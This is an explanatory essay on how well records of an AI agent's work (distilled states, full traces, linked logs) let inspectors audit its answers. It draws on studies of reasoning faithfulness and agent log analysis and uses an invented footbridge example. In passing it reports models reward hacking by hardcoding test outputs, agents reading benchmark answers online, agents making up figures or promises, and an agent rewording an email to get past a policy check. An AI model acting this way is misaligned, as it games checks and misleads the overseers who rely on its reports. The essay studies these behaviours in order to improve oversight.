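Some researchers have tried to make the answer depend more on the written record. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model split a question into smaller ones. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed. In the stricter version, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question. A final call then gives the model the original question and the collected answers.

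They compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with a version that kept everything in one context, using 1,200 questions from four benchmarks:

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, % | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake in the reasoning, % | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer, points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

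Splitting the question made the answer depend much more on the written steps, even within one context. But only separate contexts reduced the influence of the user's suggestion, and they lowered accuracy by about four points. The experiment used one model, from the Claude 1.3 generation, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

This suggests writing the agent's state entries without the whole trace in view. The software could start a new call with only one passage and one narrow question, such as "What did the repair cost, and what does the figure include?" That call wouldn't include the councillor's boast. The agent would still choose the passages and questions, though, so the boast could still influence what it looks for.

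Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, went further and removed the question as well. Their model reads the question, writes some reasoning, and then has to answer from the reasoning alone. ("Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, not on earlier history.) Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable. Write c for the trained model's reasoning, c′ for the original model's reasoning, and π and π′ for the probabilities that the two models assign. The reward is

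$$R = \ln \pi(\text{answer} \mid c) - \ln \pi'(\text{answer} \mid c')$$

For example, if the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and the original model gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39.

This training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems from 19.6% to 57.1%. A matching model that could see the question reached 63.3%. Across five sets of questions, the two models averaged 66.6% and 70.2%, so hiding the question reduced accuracy fairly little. The reasoning also became easier to check. Before training, the model listed the numbers in an addition problem and gave a wrong total; afterwards, it added them one at a time.

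When Viteri and colleagues corrupted the reasoning, the model that couldn't see the question lost an average of 8.9 points more accuracy than the one that could. They take this as evidence that its answer depends more on the reasoning. It does, but we would expect some of the difference anyway, because that model has only the reasoning to work from. The reasoning also made correct answers more probable for other models, including the much weaker GPT-2. This result is more informative because it makes a private code unlikely. Viteri and colleagues don't claim that the reasoning is fully faithful. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning that leads to it, just as an agent could settle on an answer and then choose entries for the state that support it.

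The four methods in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* change only how the model learns, and it can still see the question when it answers. The most consistent method lets only the tokens in the written reasoning contribute directly to each update of the model's weights. In one experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing visible tests. With every method, the models learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table, and their programs passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. The reasoning almost never revealed the table after ordinary training, but did so much more often after training with three of the four methods.

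In another experiment, models trained on mathematics without hints later received wrong hints. The new training didn't make them follow the hints less often, but when they followed one, its value appeared in their reasoning about 90% of the time. Ordinary training made such mentions rarer. Having the hint in the record would make a bad influence easier for an auditor to catch. Nobody in these studies trained an agent to record why it left something out of an epistemic state.

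### Testing a state

A state is short enough to edit by hand, so an auditor can test how an answer depends on it. Suppose the footbridge state has three entries: the budget of £460,000, the final cost of £452,000, and a line from the completion report that calls the repair a success. The auditor asks whether the work stayed within budget, and runs the answering call 20 times with each version of the state. All the results here are invented:

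| Input to the answering call | "Within budget" | "Over budget" | "Can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete state | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty state | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| "Success" entry deleted | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost entry deleted | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Cost changed to £472,000 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Cost changed to £472,000 and "success" entry deleted | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Different model, complete state | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Different model, cost entry deleted | 1 | 0 | 19 |

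The empty state shows that the model rarely gives this answer from training or guesswork alone. The word "success" probably pushes the model towards "within budget", even though deleting that entry alone changes nothing, probably because the true figures are enough to produce the same answer. Without the cost, the model still answers "within budget" 12 times, although the remaining entries don't support that. With a cost that is clearly over budget, it gives the wrong answer 5 times, and these errors disappear when the "success" entry is also deleted. With 20 runs each, a gap of 5 to 0 would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so the auditor should repeat the last comparison with more runs.

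The different model almost always declines to answer when the cost is missing, which suggests that the other two entries don't warrant "within budget". This result can't show how the original model used those entries. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* likewise warns that its own tests with a second model measure that model's reliance on the text.

A second model can also succeed by copying the answer from the trace or by already knowing it. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave reasoning traces from stronger models to four weaker ones. On competition mathematics, the weaker models solved 16% to 46% of the problems alone. With the complete traces, they came within 0.2 points of the stronger models' accuracy on average. Cheng and colleagues then revealed each trace in ten steps and made the weaker models answer after each one. In 94.5% of the cases that the weaker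 models eventually got right, their first correct answer came only after the trace had stated the solution, so they were probably copying it. On a broad multiple-choice exam, 64.4% of the first correct answers came before the trace stated the solution, partly because the weaker models already knew some of the material.

An auditor should therefore delete any entry that states the conclusion, such as e7 in the ContextCam run, before giving the state to another model. The auditor should also run that model with an empty state. Otherwise, a correct answer might show only that the model copied the conclusion or already knew it.

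None of the tests in the table would reveal the missing footnote, because they all start from the entries the agent chose. To test the selection, the auditor needs the trace. One option is to add the footnote to the state and see whether the answer changes. Another, adapted from the beer experiment, is to have a model answer from everything the agent read but didn't record, and look into any disagreement with the agent's answer.

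To test whether the boast influenced the selection, the auditor can copy the trace up to the point just before the agent wrote its entries, remove the boast and any notes that repeat it, and let the agent continue from there. If the agent recorded the footnote in 15 of 20 runs without the boast and in 4 of 20 with it, that would be strong evidence that the boast affected what the agent left out.

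## What inspectors can find in each record

No test of a state can reveal what the agent left out of it, so much depends on what else the operator keeps. Here are three possible arrangements:

- **State alone:** the agent answers from its state, and the operator keeps the question, the state and the answer.
- **Trace alone:** the agent answers from its trace, and the operator keeps the whole trace.
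- **Linked state:** the agent answers from its state, and the operator also keeps the trace, with a link from each entry to the step where the agent read the source.

The table applies the five audit questions to each arrangement. "Yes" means that a patient inspector could find the answer if the log is complete and accurate.

| Question | State alone | Trace alone | Linked state |
|---|---|---|---|
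| What could the answer have depended on? | The question, the entries and training | The question, the whole trace and training | The question, the entries and training; the trace also shows what could have shaped the entries |
| Does its source support each item? | Yes, while the source is available and unchanged | Yes, after finding the right passage | Yes, by following the link to the text the agent saw |
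| Do the items warrant the answer? | Partly | Yes, after picking out the relevant items | Yes |
| What did the agent find and leave out? | No | Yes, by reading the log | Yes, starting with whatever no entry cites |
| What did the agent do, and was it allowed to? | No | Yes, if the log has the necessary fields | Yes, if the log has the necessary fields |

An inspector with only the state can partly check the inference. They can judge whether the entries imply the answer, but not whether something outside the state, such as the footnote about the lighting, defeats the inference.

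Links from entries to their sources shorten the search for omissions. Software can list everything the agent read and remove the passages that entries cite. For the footbridge, that would leave the newspaper cutting, the empty payments query and the uncited parts of the minutes and the completion report. This only works if the links are precise. If the cost entry cites all of page 7, the software will treat the footnote on that page as covered and drop it from the list.

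Linked state stores more than either alternative, so inspectors can hardly find less in it. Comparing it with trace alone is fairer because both keep the full log. In that comparison, most of the advantage comes from the links, which an operator could also add to a system that answers from its trace. Hiding the trace from the final call helps inspectors only in determining what the answer could have depended on.

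### Omissions that leave no mark

Suppose the council's agent also finds a letter from Orrin & Sons billing another £30,000 for the same repair. That would bring the cost to £482,000, well over budget, but the agent doesn't record the letter. In a second run, the search never returns the letter. Both runs end with the same two entries and the same answer.

Write f for the process that turns a trace H into a state, and g for any check that uses only the state. Then

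$$f(H_1) = f(H_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(f(H_1)) = g(f(H_2))$$

If two runs produce the same state, a check of that state must give both the same verdict, however sophisticated the check is. (If the checker is a language model, its verdict may vary by chance, but the probabilities will be the same for both runs.) It can't pass the run that had nothing to report and fail the one that ignored the letter. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, makes a similar point about maps that link evidence to claims: "Different executions can share the same support view".

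The closest experiment uses an agent's final reply in place of a distilled state. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer support desk, scripted 100 correct runs, and made 300 faulty ones by changing one step in each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply stayed exactly the same. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible.

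A 14-billion-parameter model given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

Seeing the steps wasn't enough by itself. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates for faulty and correct runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100. It was also bad at spotting promises the agent had invented in the reply, even when told to check every step. Three of the four invented sentences appeared in 42 runs, and it caught one. A smaller model flagged every correct run as faulty. The faults were artificial and fairly clear-cut, so real omissions are probably harder to find.

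As Mohammadi also notes, the argument doesn't cover a judge who can look beyond the record. If the council's archive hasn't changed, an inspector can search it again and find the letter. SCOUT works on fixed text files, so this defence of keeping only the state is strongest there.

But a second search is a new investigation, and in a document of two million tokens it may take as much work as the first. It also can't show whether the agent missed the letter or saw it and left it out. The operator would fix a miss by improving the search, and an omission by improving how the agent writes entries.

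With a live source, the inspector may not be able to do even that, because the firm could take the letter off its website or the payments database could overwrite a pending invoice. Some tool results, such as a sensor reading or a reply from another agent, exist only once, so the inspector can't search them unless someone stored them.

Even a full trace can't contain evidence that the agent never came across, but it shows which queries the agent tried, so an inspector can judge whether the search was thorough enough.

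### Two failed searches in the ContextCam run

SCOUT's published run shows what a trace can add even when the source is a fixed file. When two of the agent's searches for exact phrases found nothing, it read a longer passage each time:

| Search that found nothing | Wording in the passage the agent read next |
|---|---|
| Step 9: "Weather takes as input the Location detector" or "Weather is marked N/A" | Step 11: "Weather is marked N/A and omitted from the context bundle" |
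| Step 13: "IP-based geolocation", "manual city entry" or "default city" | Step 14: "No fallback to IP-based geolocation" and "No manual city entry in current prototype" |

Three of the phrases the searches missed appear word for word in the later passages. The searches ignored case, so capitalization can't explain the misses.

There could be an innocent explanation. The log that Zhang and colleagues print labels both passages as summaries, and whoever or whatever wrote them may have reused the wording of the searches. Search tools of this kind also usually check one line at a time, so they miss a phrase that runs over a line break. More worryingly, the summaries could contain what the agent expected to find instead of what the file says. Entries e4 and e5, which establish that weather depends on location and that there is no fallback, are based on these passages.

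An inspector reading only the state would have no reason to ask this question, because both entries are clear, have line numbers, and look as solid as the others. An inspector reading the trace would see the question but couldn't answer it, because the trace holds only the summaries. Using the anchors, anyone with the original file could check lines 1216–1238 and 6350–6368 in a few minutes. This is a good case for linked state, since the inspector needs the trace to become suspicious and the anchors to check the suspicion quickly. It also shows that the log should store tool output verbatim.

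### What reading full logs has uncovered

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects problems that researchers found by reading logs. Some agents got the right answer by opening a copy of the test's own dataset online, or by finding the solution in a blog post. Customer service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. The final score doesn't distinguish these runs from ordinary successes and failures. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) notes that web tests give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

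They also examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Language models read the logs and people checked the results, finding errors or ambiguous instructions in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. This increase should be read with some caution because the search began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, and removing those raises the average more than removing flawed tasks that agents happened to pass.

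Logs can also show that a correct answer was a guess. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered multiple-choice questions by running a simulator. The researchers kept every message, tool call and result, and reran 11,007 of the simulator calls. For each numerical question, they could check whether the agent had computed the right value, whether the value had ever appeared in its context, and whether it had chosen the matching option. Some answers were right even though the agent never saw the value. An inspector with only the distilled state could catch this if no entry contained the number. If the agent had written its guess into an entry, the inspector would need the trace.

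The action log can also be wrong. To score a run, some graders perform the correct actions in the same simulated environment that the agent used. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that the software had written the grader's actions into the agent's action list in 68% of 2,334 airline records. These records looked normal, and an inspector who trusted them would credit agents with steps they never took. The action log is probably still the most reliable part of a trace.

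### How well people find errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured what people actually find, whereas everything so far concerns what an inspector could find. Each of its three studies used an agent that browses the web and had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which shows each step, short summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only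 two.

The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished run. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps. A *citation* summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, whether the agent had confirmed each point, and what it had assumed. The full trace was always available.

| Summary | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong, % | Correct judgments overall, % | Average time, seconds |
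|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1 | 57.1 | 391 |
| Citation | 52.2 | 62.9 | 390 |
| Specification | 65.2 | 77.1 | 525 |

Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may account for some of the gap, but the participants' comments also help explain it. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides that process. One preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. These results suggest adding assumptions and failed searches to a SCOUT-style state, which most closely resembles the citation summary.

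The third study put a specification, linked to the trace, next to the ordinary display. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% without it, and the average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds. Each figure covers 48 judgments, so the difference in accuracy is two answers. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgments came from cases where the agent was right and users of the ordinary display doubted it.

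Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, with their average rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This is a worry for epistemic states, which also present neat lists with a source for everything. The estimate is rough because there were 12 participants, so I would want a much larger study before assuming that a tidy record makes people better inspectors.

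Structure produced better results in other studies, but on easier tasks. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They were faster with a structured interface than with the agent's own log viewer, and got 93% right instead of 80%. These questions involved looking up facts about a run, which is easier than noticing that the agent has made a mistake.

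Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. The users doubted the summaries agents write about their own work and preferred records of actions that they could verify. An epistemic state is also the agent's own account of its work, so these users would probably want the linked source text next to each entry.

Full logs also cause problems for readers. *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long runs, found that some had to build their own tables and graphs because the order of the log didn't suit their questions. Ideas the agent had abandoned were especially hard to recover because they left no sign in the finished work.

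None of these studies gave people an epistemic state without the trace, so nobody has directly measured how many errors inspectors find under each of the three arrangements.

### Linking claims to the log

*LEDGER* is the working system closest to linked state. It runs alongside a coding agent and copies the session's transcript unchanged. A second model then groups the records into steps and phases and connects them with labelled links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". An inspector can start from a claim, follow the links to a table or test result, and open the original record.

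In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing graphs. The first version passed the tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard, and wrote a test for it. The finished code is one function and the final report mentions one successful test run, but the map shows that two test runs covered different behaviours. An inspector can therefore see how much the agent checked each part of the claim. A list of established facts would probably have lost this distinction.

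The agent in these demonstrations answers from its ordinary context, so the map doesn't limit what could have influenced the answer. The links are also a model's interpretation. The paper warns that they can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, which is why the original records stay visible. The evidence is two demonstrations, and nobody measured whether inspectors found more errors with the map.

### What current records lack

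A log doesn't help an inspector much if it leaves out important events. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, or that the agent changed the text, tried again and got a person's approval. Without those events, an inspector can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the rules. A distilled state would normally contain none of these events, because it records facts about the question, not the agent's conduct.

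They list five things a record must allow: recovering the actions, seeing the whole course of the run, checking it against policy, finding who was responsible, and trusting that nobody has altered the evidence. For the last of these, they describe four levels of protection:

1. Anyone with access can change the records unnoticed.
2. The system can add records but not delete or reorder them.
3. Each record includes a fingerprint of the one before, so altering one breaks the chain.
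4. A digital signature lets outsiders verify the records without trusting the system that produced them.

An operator could protect a linked state the same way, by including the fingerprint of the relevant log record in each anchor. Otherwise, someone could edit the trace to match the entries without detection.

Strong protection appears to add little delay. Nian and colleagues describe a tool that intercepts each action, checks it against policy, and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a model often takes seconds to respond. They also report 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects, but this is only indirect evidence about auditability, because a project can have security flaws and still keep good logs. All the tools in their measurements are their own, and they haven't carried out a complete audit of a working system.

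Wang and colleagues similarly find that few systems report any protection against tampering, and that none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the full chain from an agent's sources to its final action. They also distinguish support from influence, since a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. Their selection of papers wasn't exhaustive, and no independent reader checked their classifications.

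### The cost of keeping everything

Reading is the largest cost. Kirgis and colleagues mention logs of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Reading one would take about 50 hours at 250 words a minute, and no operator will pay for that on every answer.

Models can do much of the first pass through the logs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is far easier than doing the agent's job, and the support-desk results fit this. But when faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make many flags wrong. The model that checked every step flagged none of 100 correct runs, though its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5% of runs had faults, only 55% of the model's flags would be right.

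Operators can also read a random sample of runs. If 2% of runs contain a serious omission, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If inspectors notice only half of the omissions in the runs they read, roughly in line with the third study of the browsing agent, they need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of noticing one. Links help here too, because the list of uncited material is much shorter than the log.

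Storage is a smaller problem for text. A million tokens take up about 4 megabytes, so a thousand such runs a day would produce roughly 1.5 terabytes a year before compression. Screenshots and copies of web pages could make the total many times larger.

Private data is harder to handle. A query to the council's payments database might return bank details for firms unrelated to the footbridge. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data protection law, such as the European Union's GDPR, which requires organizations to keep no more personal data than they need. They suggest redaction and restricted access. Redaction can remove a field that an inspector needs to check a rule, and they don't show which methods would leave the records good enough for an audit.

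*Always-On Agents* warns that a deletion may reach only some of an agent's stores, so a deleted record can survive in something derived from it. With linked state, software could find every entry that came from a deleted page. The operator would have to decide whether to delete those entries too or keep facts that nobody can check any more.

Companies that sell models also have a commercial reason to show less of their models' reasoning, because competitors can train their own models on detailed traces. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to make traces less useful for this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the altered mathematical reasoning from 1 to 5 on whether each step was identifiable, relevant and checkable. Traces from the method that changed the text more aggressively got fewer high scores, so protection against copying can make reasoning harder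 to audit.

One person also rated 30 of the traces without knowing which method had produced each one. The two sets of ratings agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and differed by 0.4 points on average. These ratings measure whether a trace *looks* checkable, not whether a reader would find the errors in it. Short mathematical solutions are also much easier to follow than an agent's log.

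A practical compromise is to keep the state for as long as the answer matters, and the trace for a fixed period under restricted access. If the council kept its traces for a year, a resident who disputed the footbridge answer in month eleven could still learn that the agent had seen the letter from Orrin & Sons. Once the trace was deleted, the inspector would have only the two entries and whatever was still in the archive.
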